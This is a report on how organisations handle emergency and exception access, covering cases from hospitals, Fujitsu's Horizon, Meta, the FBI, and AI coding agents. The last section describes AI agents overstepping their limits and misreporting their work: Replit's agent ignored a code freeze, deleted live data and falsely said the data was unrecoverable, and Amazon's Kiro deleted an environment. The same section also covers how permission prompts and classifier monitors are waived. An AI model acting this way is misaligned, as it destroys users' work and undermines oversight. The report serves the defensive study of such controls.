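Over the two months, secretaries used an average of 19.9 exceptions each and administrative officers used 43, compared with 7.6 for senior doctors. These averages imply that the two office groups together accounted for about half of all exceptions. Much of their work, such as answering an insurer, probably begins after treatment has ended, when no current decision connects them to the patient.

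The table shows the reasons staff selected, which may differ from their real reasons for opening the record. Hystad also asked a panel of staff to rank the system's problems. The top two were gaps in the rules: the system gave access automatically in too few situations, and the list offered too few reasons that matched the real one. The risk of choosing the wrong reason came third. Panel members agreed only weakly on the order (0.15 on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement), so the exact ranking means little.

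### Overrides on medicine cabinets

Many hospitals keep drugs on the ward in automated cabinets, which control and record who takes what. In a common arrangement, a pharmacist checks a doctor's order before the drug appears on the cabinet's list for that patient. A nurse who can't wait for the pharmacist can use an override to take the drug before this check. This may save a life during a cardiac arrest, but at other times it removes a check that could have caught a wrong dose or an allergy.

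*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 publications about automated dispensing cabinets. Many reported benefits. At a British mental health hospital, the average time nurses took to give a dose fell from 2.94 minutes to 2.37 after the cabinets arrived. But one of the American articles warned that frequent overrides outside emergencies endanger patients and contribute to medication errors. The warning doesn't show how common such overrides are. A Canadian study in the review found that cabinets had fallen short partly because the hospital had not considered how nurses already worked, including their practice of splitting doses.

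In December 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville died after a nurse used an override and took the wrong drug from a medication cabinet. A doctor had ordered Versed, a sedative, to calm the patient before a scan. The nurse typed "VE" into the cabinet and did not find Versed, because it was listed under its generic name, midazolam. The nurse switched to the override, searched again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing.

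A 2018 investigation by the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services found that a pharmacist had already approved the order for the sedative. The right drug was available without an override, but the nurse had mistaken a problem with the search for a refusal. The override skipped the pharmacist's review and widened the choice from the drugs approved for this patient to a general stock that included a paralytic. Reading the label on the vial could still have prevented the death, but the nurse missed that too. In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide.

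The nurse told the Tennessee nursing board that staff at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, and that the hospital had told them to do so to get around delays while it replaced its record system. The nurse was facing punishment and so had an interest in saying this. At the trial, a medication safety officer from the hospital agreed that the cabinets had had technical problems, but testified that the hospital had fixed them weeks before the death. If both accounts are right, staff may have kept using overrides after the reason for them had gone.

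Unlike the Norwegian record systems, Vanderbilt's cabinets gave nurses one override for both emergencies and everyday delays. A nurse who wanted a routine drug quickly used the same function as one treating a cardiac arrest, so neither staff nor reviewers could tell from an override whether anything unusual was happening.

### Emergency changes and firefighter accounts

Similarly, many companies that run large computer systems require approval for each change to a live system but let staff make an "emergency change" with less review, or with the review afterwards. In companies that use SAP's business software, an employee can use a "firefighter" account to get broad extra rights for a limited time. The software logs what the employee does, and someone else is supposed to read the log.

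The hospital figures don't measure how often companies use these routes for ordinary work. A company can measure this, but the obvious measure, emergency changes as a share of all changes, is easy to misread. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 50, or 5%, are emergencies. If it bundles the 950 routine changes into 400 larger ones, the emergency share rises to 11%, although there are still only 50 emergencies. The bank would learn more by counting how many of the 50 followed an actual fault and how many repeated a task from the month before.

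Repeated use of emergency access doesn't always mean that something is wrong. Suppose an accountant at a bank borrows a firefighter account at the end of every month to correct entries in the books. The bank may have good reason not to grant those rights permanently, since someone who can both enter and correct payments could hide a theft. But because the task recurs every month, a colleague can approve it in advance. The bank should treat it as just-in-time access and keep the firefighter account for unexpected faults.

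### Telling the causes apart

Overrides can become routine because the rules don't fit the work, approval is slow, nobody asks about the overrides afterwards, or people are used to them. An organisation needs to know which cause it is dealing with, since punishing nurses for overriding a bad rule, for example, won't fix it.

When the access rules are at fault, the same people override them for the same tasks, and their reasons prove valid when someone checks. Sørlandet's secretaries seem to fit this pattern. Røstad used the reasons in the Central Norway logs to find gaps in the rules, and proposed six additions to the list of standard reasons. One was for patients who were on the ward but whom the hospital had registered incorrectly, so the system blocked access to their records.

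Slow approval leads people to override the normal check for requests it would have allowed. These overrides should cluster when approvers are busy or off duty. A hospital could ask pharmacists to review a sample of overridden drug orders the next day and note which they would have approved and how long the nurse would have waited. If the pharmacists would have rejected many of the orders, faster approval would not have helped.

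It is harder to show that staff override access controls because they expect nobody to ask why. One sign would be a much lower override rate on a ward whose manager reads the log than on a ward that does the same work but whose manager doesn't. Another would be a fall in the rate soon after reviewers start asking questions. Carelessly chosen reasons are weaker evidence. The heavy users at Rikshospitalet who didn't choose a reason deliberately may have had good grounds for opening the records but doubted that anyone would read what they selected.

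Staff can keep overriding access controls out of habit after the original cause is gone, as may have happened at Vanderbilt. A simple test for this habit is to shuffle the list of reasons on the override screen. If whichever reason is at the top becomes the most popular, staff are clicking without reading. Some of Hystad's panel wanted to avoid choosing at all by setting one standard reason for every record they opened. This would save time, but the log would contain the same reason for an insurer's request and for snooping on a neighbour.

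These causes also reinforce one another. A rule that doesn't fit the work produces thousands of legitimate overrides, too many to review. Staff notice that nobody asks about them, and after a few months they stop thinking about the warning. Fixing the rules first usually makes sense, because once the legitimate overrides are gone, reviewers have time to look closely at the rest.

### Is this normalization of deviance?

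The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the US space shuttle that broke apart shortly after its launch in January 1986. The rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers investigated and decided that the risk was acceptable, and the next flights returned safely. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept. In Vaughan's account, the engineers' and managers' idea of what was normal had changed, so they did not think they were breaking rules, and they mostly followed NASA's procedures.

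This explanation fits the Norwegian hospitals only in part. Their general exception existed for lawful access that the rules had missed, so a secretary who used it to answer an insurer was not deviating from good practice. The logs also cover only a month or two, which is too short a period to tell whether use grew over time or was high from the start. The explanation better fits how staff treated the reasons for access. They were supposed to think about why they needed a record, but many of the heaviest users at Rikshospitalet had stopped doing so. No patient was visibly harmed as a result, so nothing prompted them to start again.

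Vanderbilt is a closer match, because the override there bypassed a safety check. Most overrides presumably ended with the right drug and an unharmed patient, which would have made the next one feel safe. But if the nurse's account is accurate, the practice began suddenly, with a technical problem and an instruction from the hospital, rather than growing through small steps.

If Vaughan's account applies and staff no longer see overrides as unusual, asking them to report unusual ones will achieve little. A hospital could instead decide in advance how many overrides a ward should need, for example 20 a week, and require someone from outside the ward to investigate whenever the number is higher. That threshold would stay the same even if the staff's sense of what is normal changed.

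### Bringing the numbers down

Hystad's figures include no count from before Sørlandet switched to decision-based access, so they don't show whether the switch reduced overrides. Comparing them with figures from the eight hospitals in Central Norway doesn't help either, because those hospitals used a different record system and the two sets of figures may measure different things.

Sørlandet's record system shows the difference between labelling an exception and removing the need for it. By 2013, the system offered standard reasons that matched four of Røstad's six proposals. A better list makes the log more informative, but a secretary still has to override the access controls. To reduce overrides, a hospital has to turn a recurring reason into an access rule. For example, when a manager assigns an insurer's request to a secretary, the system could open that patient's record to the secretary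 until the reply has gone out.

A hospital can also reduce overrides by giving everyone more access, but patients then have less privacy. Sørlandet did this to some extent. After staff complained that the exceptions were cumbersome, the trust gave them wider access than it had originally wanted, partly for patient safety. The override rate is therefore a poor target unless managers also track how many records each person can open.

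Making overrides harder can push staff towards workarounds that the exception log doesn't record. Healthcare Dive reports a survey of health workers in which 73.6% said they had received a colleague's password. All the residents (doctors in specialist training) surveyed, and 57.5% of the nurses, had used another person's password. The researchers recruited people through Facebook and email, so those with experiences to report may have been more likely to answer. But they plausibly argue that when security gets too much in the way of the work, staff come to feel that breaking the rules is right. When staff use a colleague's login, as the Norwegian nurses did to write notes, the log records the wrong person and the entry looks like ordinary access.

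To test whether asking staff about their overrides reduces them, a hospital could copy the design of *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*. In that trial, a monitoring system at a large academic medical center flagged 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission between January and July 2018. The researchers randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email the same night, saying that the system had identified the access and that it violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 received nothing. The trial studied snooping, not legitimate overrides. For overrides, the hospital could email a random half of the staff who use them and ask what they needed. Over the following months, it could compare how often the two groups overrode the system again, borrowed passwords, or treated patients without reading the record.

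## How have exception paths been abused?

Most people who override a check every day are only trying to get their work done, but others have used the same overrides for money, out of curiosity or to avoid asking permission. The fullest evidence comes from the British Post Office, because a lawsuit and a public inquiry made internal records public. The records show very weak control over a powerful role, although they don't show that anyone used it with bad intentions.

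### Horizon: a temporary role that a whole team kept

Post Office branches in Britain keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplies. The subpostmasters who run the branches had to cover shortfalls that Horizon reported, even when they believed the figures were wrong. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them. In December 2019 the High Court ruled on a claim by 555 subpostmasters, including on whether Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing.

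A role called APPSUP made this possible. Fujitsu's *RA Report* (2021), written for the Post Office, describes it as full read and write access to all of Horizon's Oracle databases, including the one that holds the branches' accounts. Fujitsu intended the role for emergencies. In a 2011 support ticket, one of its software architects wrote that support engineers should normally be able only to read data, and that when they had to correct live data urgently, they should get APPSUP temporarily, with the security team's authorisation, and attach a log of the session. The two sides' experts agreed that someone with the role could do almost anything on Horizon.

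In practice, every engineer in Fujitsu's third-line support team, which handled the hardest faults, had the role all the time, starting when Fujitsu created their accounts. One engineer wrote on the same ticket, "When we go off piste we use appsup," meaning that they used it when no prepared script covered the problem. Fujitsu had designed a form of just-in-time access, but it had become standing privilege. A later entry on the ticket recorded that the customer, the Post Office, was not aware of this problem.

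The logs did not record enough to make up for this. Fujitsu had no logs of privileged users' activity from before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs showed when someone logged on and off but not what they did in between. The experts agreed that even the later logs were not a useful source of evidence about remote access. Fujitsu also used change forms to document corrections to data, but staff completed a significant share of these after making the corrections. In many cases, the person who raised the form was also meant to monitor the work.

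#### What the 2,175 uses were for

The subpostmasters' expert counted 2,175 uses of the APPSUP role between 2009 and 2019. The Post Office's expert thought this was consistent with about one use every working day, which is frequent for a role Fujitsu reserved for extreme circumstances.

The Post Office's solicitors, Womble Bond Dickinson, thought the total was misleading. Their analysis for the trial, *Coyne 2 Report — Remote Access*, includes a breakdown from Fujitsu, which said that 94 of the log entries were refused requests and 1,730 were scripted jobs that the Post Office had asked for and that had no financial effect on branches. Fujitsu counted all of one user's entries within an hour as a single session, and estimated that the other 351 entries came from 284 sessions, or fewer than three a month.

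This breakdown is plausible, but it comes from the companies whose conduct was in dispute. The solicitors had not yet asked for the underlying records, and they acknowledged that the only thorough way to find out what happened in the 284 sessions was to read each one's support ticket. A Fujitsu manager told the court that he could not recall anyone using the role to change transaction data, but he could not rule it out and had not examined the logs. Even if the breakdown is right, about 80% of the entries were for scripted work that the solicitors conceded was arguably routine, and a narrower tool could probably have done that work without giving anyone unrestricted access to the database.

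The judge found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit and delete transaction data without a subpostmaster's knowledge or consent, and that doing so had in some instances affected the reliability of branch accounts. The Post Office therefore could not safely assume that only the subpostmaster had changed a branch's accounts. However, the findings cover several roles and tools, some of them on an older version of Horizon. They don't establish that a particular use of APPSUP changed a branch's balance, let alone led to a conviction.

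#### One use in detail

A 2017 case shows how the role worked in an ordinary repair. A branch had gone from two terminals to one, but someone was still logged in on the removed terminal. Horizon treated that session as unfinished, which prevented the branch from closing its accounting period. The subpostmaster reported the problem on 26 October. Nearly four weeks later, a Post Office manager agreed that Fujitsu could delete the session, on condition that the branch was told it would be liable for any resulting loss or gain.

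In December a Fujitsu engineer asked the security team for APPSUP and put the database command in the ticket. The command was supposed to delete failed or recovering sessions on one terminal in one branch. In the version reproduced by the solicitors Womble Bond Dickinson, it joined the branch, the terminal and the status "failed" with "and", then added the status "recovering" with "or". Because databases group conditions joined by "and" before they apply an "or", the command would also have deleted every recovering session at every other branch. The solicitors quote the engineer's note that the operation was complete, but not the command finally run, so the mistake may have been corrected first.

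The deletion didn't solve the problem. On 2 January, more than nine weeks after the subpostmaster's report, the engineer got the role again and deleted a second record. The solicitors say that both deletions removed only markers showing that a Horizon session needed recovery, not transaction data, and they may well be right. The case also shows the limits of approving a person and a purpose, because only someone who read the command closely and knew the database language could see that it wasn't limited to one branch. The subpostmaster, who would have to pay for any loss, was not one of the approvers.

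#### How it came to light

Fujitsu's access became known mainly because people outside the company kept asking about it. A former support engineer gave evidence for the subpostmasters that Fujitsu could insert transactions into branch accounts remotely. Fujitsu's witnesses disputed this at first but had accepted it by the time they appeared in court. One of them confirmed that such a transaction could look as though the subpostmaster had made it. Much of the other evidence came from the support tickets, which the Post Office had once called irrelevant to the case.

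In 2011, the Post Office's auditors reported that they had "again identified" weaknesses in its suppliers' control of their systems. *Fourth Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2024), a Fujitsu director's evidence to the public inquiry, acknowledges that outside audits raised concerns about privileged access in 2011, 2012 and 2017.

Fujitsu's policies, which Patterson traces back to the 1990s, already contained most of the safeguards that were missing in practice.

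| Safeguard | Fujitsu's rules | Fujitsu's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary access | Engineers get APPSUP only when they need it | The whole support team had it by default until October 2016 |
| A second person | Two people present at every change to live data, in a policy from 1998 | Former staff told the inquiry that they could skip procedures without detection |
| A record of commands | A continuous record of all administrators' commands, in a policy in force from December 2011 | Logs of privileged users showed only logons and logoffs until July 2015 |

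#### What changed

On 18 October 2016, Fujitsu stopped giving engineers the APPSUP role by default and made them request it. By early 2021, according to Fujitsu, each use required approval from three parts of the Post Office, then from Fujitsu's service operations and security teams. A second engineer witnessed the work, and both names went on the ticket. Engineers used the role about twice a month in 2020, down from once every working day. The drop may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier figure counts log entries and the later one may count whole sessions.

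This process is much stricter, but it has gaps. Fujitsu says a witness is less likely to be present when the role is used outside working hours, though it calls such use extremely rare. It also says the logs of privileged activity are so large, and so mixed with other entries, that checking them by hand would be "practically unworkable". The two companies had many times discussed buying software to analyse the logs, but had not done so. The role's listed uses also included a monthly tidying of reports, which is not an emergency.

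Fujitsu also says that its staff do not use APPSUP to correct branch balances or amend financial transactions. The role can do both, according to *POA Improvements Log* (Browell, 2024), a draft internal list of changes by Fujitsu's security chief for the Post Office contract. Fujitsu decided not to use it that way, but nobody documented the decision or its date, so an outsider can't tell which past uses Fujitsu's statement covers. Some permitted actions, such as deleting a corrupt message that stops a user from logging on, can also affect a balance indirectly. In those cases, the Post Office decides whether the branch needs a correction.

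Record-keeping was the last thing to improve. Browell says Fujitsu began in March 2023, more than three years after the judgment, to log every command its staff ran on the branch database. It finished installing log-analysis software that November. *Post Office Account User Access Guide* (Denbali, 2023), Fujitsu's instructions to staff, still allows emergency access outside business hours with one duty manager's approval and paperwork afterwards. This is reasonable for a night-time failure, provided the new logs work and someone reads them.

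### Meta: account recovery for sale

Meta had an internal tool for helping people who were locked out of their Facebook or Instagram accounts and could not recover them through the automated process. Employees called it "Oops", short for Online Operations. It was intended for special cases, such as employees' friends and relatives, business partners and public figures. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2022 that some workers had used it to take over accounts or had sold their help to outsiders.

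Meta's employees and some contractors, including security guards at its offices, could use the tool. The guards had no obvious need to reset strangers' accounts. Requests handled through the tool rose from about 22,000 in 2017 to about 50,000 in 2020. Meta evidently kept some record of each request, since it could count them and trace suspicious ones to individual workers. The records were less useful for establishing the most important fact, whether the person asking for help owned the account.

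According to the Journal, some workers took thousands of dollars in bribes from hackers. People were willing to pay to get into accounts because Meta offered most users little human support, and a locked account could cost a business or an online celebrity a lot of money. Some of the buyers may have been the real owners, who had found no other way back in and were paying for help that Meta might have provided itself. Others were paying for access to someone else's account.

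An internal investigation uncovered the misuse, and the public learned of it from the newspaper. Meta dismissed or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over about a year. It said it would keep acting against people who sell such services, but said little publicly about changes to the tool. The dismissals show that review can work when the log names the right person, but they don't show how many sales Meta missed.

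### Patient records: opening a file without a reason

Where hospital staff can authorise their own access to patient records, they can also open records out of curiosity. A decision by the Dutch data protection authority describes a case from 2018, when a well-known Dutch television personality was a patient at the HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague. Dozens of employees with no part in the patient's care opened the file. The hospital's system logged who had opened it, and the hospital used the log to investigate. It formally warned 85 employees and reported the breach to the authority.

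The regulator then examined the hospital's security as a whole. In 2019 it fined the hospital €460,000 because the hospital did not check often enough who was looking at which records, and did not always require a second form of identification, such as a staff card along with a password, to log in to them. The regulator also threatened a penalty of €100,000 for every two weeks that the problems continued after a deadline in October, up to €300,000. A court later reduced the €460,000 fine to €350,000.

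The first ground is more relevant here, because the hospital had the evidence to identify the snoopers but checked it too rarely for staff to worry about being caught. A second form of identification does less to prevent this kind of abuse, because the employees were using their own accounts. It mainly stops people from using a stolen password or a colleague's login, which also makes the log more trustworthy.

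The decision concerned access to records in general, so it doesn't show how often staff abuse an emergency button. It also involved a famous patient, and Oslo University Hospital found that checks work best on such patients' records. If 85 employees had each opened a different neighbour's file, there would have been no single suspicious file to investigate.

### Emergency requests for other people's data

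Police sometimes need a phone company's or website's records faster than a court can act, for example to find a kidnapped child. US law lets a company hand over customer records voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The company has to decide quickly, with little evidence beyond what the requester says, and both officials and criminals have taken advantage of this.

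#### The FBI's "exigent letters"

After the September 2001 attacks, an FBI unit that analysed phone records began sending phone companies letters that requested data and cited "exigent circumstances", meaning an emergency. Many of the letters said that the FBI had already asked prosecutors for subpoenas, which would follow. Staff from three phone companies worked in the same office as the unit, so agents could hand them requests in person.

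The unit sent more than 700 of these letters between 2003 and 2006. The US Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that many involved no emergency and that often nobody had asked for a subpoena. Agents also made requests by email, over the phone and on sticky notes. The FBI documented the requests so poorly that it could not reliably show which had been urgent. Some of the records it improperly obtained belonged to journalists.

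The letters came to light because Congress had ordered the inspector general to review a separate power, national security letters, which let the FBI demand certain records without a judge's approval. The inspector general reported on the exigent letters in 2007 and in much more detail in 2010. By then, the FBI had tried to cover records it already had by issuing national security letters for them after the fact, which the inspector general also found improper. The FBI banned exigent letters in 2007, and the phone companies' staff later left the FBI's offices.

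This case differed from the bribery at Meta because the agents were generally investigating terrorism and seem to have wanted speed more than personal gain. But the phone companies had no independent way to know whether an emergency existed, and their staff worked alongside the agents. The companies accepted promises of later paperwork instead of checking requests beforehand, and nobody made sure the paperwork arrived.

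#### Criminals who posed as police

Outsiders have also abused emergency data requests, by breaking into police officers' email accounts or forging the requests. In March 2022 the security journalist Brian Krebs described a trade in fake requests. Bloomberg then reported that Apple and Meta had given users' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who sent forged requests in 2021. Criminals used data from such requests to harass people and, in some cases, to extort them.

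The companies had records of these requests, but the records named the police officer the hacker had impersonated. Discord, a messaging service, said it had confirmed that one request came from a genuine police account and learned only later that a criminal controlled the account. Checking the account confirmed where the message came from, but could not show that an officer had written it or that anyone was in danger.

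A company can guard against this by calling the police force on a number it finds independently. That takes time, and the United States alone has thousands of police forces, some of which may not answer at night. A company that refuses every doubtful request may refuse a real one while a child is missing. Some companies have moved requests to dedicated portals that verify officers more thoroughly, but a criminal with an officer's login can still get in. In November 2024, the FBI warned companies that criminals were still advertising access to police email accounts for this purpose.

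### Attacks on the access products themselves

In the cases so far, someone misused a route that an organisation had opened on purpose. Attackers can also target the software that controls the route. Privileged access management products are attractive targets because they hold the passwords for many systems or can connect to them, so a single break-in may give an attacker access to all those systems.

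BeyondTrust sells privileged-access software and a service that lets support staff control a user's computer remotely. In December 2024 it noticed unusual activity in the remote-support service and found that attackers had obtained one of its digital keys, which they could use to reset passwords inside the service. BeyondTrust cancelled the key, identified 17 affected customers and notified them.

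One was the US Treasury, which told Congress at the end of the month that the attackers had used the key to override the service's security, reach some employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. It blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, and China denied the accusation. The Treasury learned of the intrusion from its supplier, BeyondTrust, almost a week after the company first saw signs of trouble.

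This was not strictly abuse of an exception path, since nobody had authorised the attackers to use the key, but it does affect how much an organisation can rely on such a path. Even if the Treasury had required two managers to approve every support session, the approvals would not have stopped an attacker who controlled the service that was supposed to enforce them. An organisation that buys a product to remove standing privilege from its administrators may be giving much of that privilege to the product. It therefore needs logs that the product cannot alter and a way to disconnect the product quickly.

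### Where each case failed

An exception path can fail when someone grants access, when the system records its use, or when someone reviews the record. The cases involved different combinations of these failures.

| Case | Grant | Record | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Failed: a whole team kept an emergency role | Failed: no commands logged for years | Failed: auditors' warnings brought slow change |
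| Meta | Failed: people who did not need the tool had it | Mostly worked: Meta could identify workers | Worked late |
| HagaZiekenhuis | Failed: staff could open an unrelated patient's file | Worked | Failed: checks were too rare |
| Exigent letters | Failed: companies accepted claims of an emergency | Failed | Failed inside the FBI; an outside review worked years later |
| Forged police requests | Failed: companies trusted a stolen identity | Misled: it named a real officer | Often depended on someone noticing the theft |

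Every case involved a failure in granting access, which is unsurprising because exception routes check people less than usual. The differences in what each organization recorded seem more important. The Dutch hospital could name 85 employees, and Meta could dismiss the workers it caught, but Fujitsu and the FBI could not reconstruct what their own staff had done, even when a court or an inspector general asked. An organization can improve on a weak review later only if its systems logged what people did.

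A poor record also harms people who have done nothing wrong. A Fujitsu engineer who used APPSUP only to clear stuck sessions has no good way to prove it. When there is an unexplained shortfall, neither the subpostmaster nor the Post Office can show whether someone else changed the accounts.

These cases are not a fair sample. Each became public because of something unusual, such as a famous patient, a newspaper's sources, an order from Congress or hundreds of subpostmasters willing to sue. The list omits abuse that nobody noticed or that an organisation dealt with quietly, so we can't use it to estimate how common abuse is or whether hospitals suffer more of it than banks. It also probably over-represents organisations with good logs, because abuse is easier to find there. An organisation that has never caught anyone misusing its emergency access may have honest staff, or it may have logs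 like Horizon's, which for years recorded only that an engineer had logged on and off.

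## How do AI agents get privileged access, and who can waive the checks?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps, such as reading files, running commands and changing a database. It needs access to the systems it works on, and people often give it their own access. In the payment example, the administrator might ask a coding agent to repair the damaged table and leave it running under the administrator's account. The agent could then do anything the administrator could.

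### Borrowed credentials and separate identities

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments and talks with companies, describes several shortcuts for giving agents access. People give agents their passwords, or run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts. When an administrator does this, the log shows the administrator's name whether the administrator or the agent ran a command. Norwegian hospitals had the same problem when nurses wrote notes under a colleague's login.

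Another shortcut is to give the agent an API key, a string of characters that a program presents to use a service. Anyone who has the key can use it, and it usually gives access to the whole service. People also leave keys in configuration files and logs. A long-lived key is therefore standing privilege that is easy to copy.

NIST recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to the person or system that runs it, with narrow, short-lived credentials. Much of the technology already exists. SPIFFE, for example, gives a running program a cryptographic identity. OAuth 2.0 lets a user delegate limited rights through a token that the program presents with its requests. Extensions to OAuth can limit a token to a particular transaction, or tie it to its rightful holder so that a thief can't use a copy. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such tokens.

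Deciding what the token should allow is harder. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An administrator can list the rights a payroll program needs because it does the same thing every month, but an agent instructed to fix the payment system might need almost any right.

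The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a November conference talk. NIST has released a summary of the comments, but the NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as being in the planning stage. None of the paper's questions deals with emergency access.

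*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a stricter design in which the agent has no credentials for changing live systems. The agent proposes one change, such as opening a particular firewall port. A separate system checks the proposal against policy and signs a certificate for that change. A program called a broker then makes the change if the certificate passes eight checks. For example, the request must match the certificate exactly, the certificate must be unused, and the firewall must not have changed too much since the approval.

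The broker creates a temporary credential for each change. In He and Yu's prototype, the credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, and 900 seconds on AWS, the minimum AWS allows. A certificate for one change can therefore produce a credential that works for 15 minutes on AWS. The prototype limits what the credential can do and sends requests through a program that checks their contents.

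The design works only if live systems refuse changes from everyone but the broker. It also fails closed, so if the broker can't check whether a certificate is still valid, it starts blocking everything within about five seconds. In such emergencies, He and Yu leave the response to people, who use break-glass accounts that have a separate login and audit and that the agent can't access.

### Permission prompts

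Many coding agents use a simpler gate: they ask the user before taking a risky step. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. The user could read the proposed command and approve or reject it.

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the Porto hospital pilot, by contrast, doctors turned back at about 44% of the warnings. Most of Claude Code's prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, which suggests they pay more attention to occasional, larger decisions.

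To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

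The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers who were. Boredom with a paid task could also explain some of the decline. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting a replacement for the prompts. The study is still better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% figure, because approving the planted command was always a mistake.

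Users can also waive the prompts in advance. In June 2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule to approve some commands automatically. Most of these rules covered tools such as Python, which can run almost any code, so they allowed far more than a user might have realised. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. This exception path has become routine, much like the general exception in Norwegian hospitals.

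Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with at least 750 sessions. Part of the increase may come from users who always wanted more independence but were slow to change the default, according to a copy of the study in The Greek Courier (2026).

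Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but it works only if they are watching and the damage is slow enough to stop.

### Software as the approver

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, uses another AI model as the approver. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans.

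Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent read files and edit those inside the project without approval, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then takes a closer look at anything it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if there is no user to ask.

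In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that it had allowed. Both allowed 110, about one in ten of the dangerous commands.

The classifier did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. An early version let through 17% of these, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The same version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

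Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Auto mode seems clearly better than a tired user who approves everything, but it may be worse than a careful one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

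Users and company administrators can still waive the classifier's checks. A user can switch to another mode, and an administrator can choose the default mode for everyone or turn auto mode off. Anthropic has made some waivers harder. While auto mode is on, it ignores users' broadest approval rules, such as those for Python. It is also meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending secret data outside the company. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which at least makes the exception deliberate.

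### Two incidents: Replit and AWS

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes software from a user's descriptions, deleted live data belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using it to build an app. Lemkin had declared a "code freeze" and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, including 11 warnings in capital letters, according to his company, SaaStr. The agent still ran destructive commands on the live database after its queries came back empty.

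The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it but had lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent's deletion of live data was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The code freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, which the system did not enforce. At the time, Replit used the same database for testing and for live data, which allowed the agent's mistaken deletion to reach the live data. Replit's main remedy was to put testing and live data in separate databases, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores its instructions again. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes.

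Those involved in the second incident disagree about its cause. In December 2025, AWS had a disruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. The Decoder reports that four people told the Financial Times the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*.

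Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

Both explanations can be true. The role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did or whether anyone approved that step. A person with the same role could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but an engineer who knew the system might have looked for a smaller repair first. If the newspaper's sources are right, the engineers had also waived the prompt that Kiro normally shows. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Amazon sells Kiro and so has a reason to blame the role, and the newspaper's sources are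 anonymous.

Amazon responded by introducing "mandatory peer review for production access", which suggests that an approval step was missing. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

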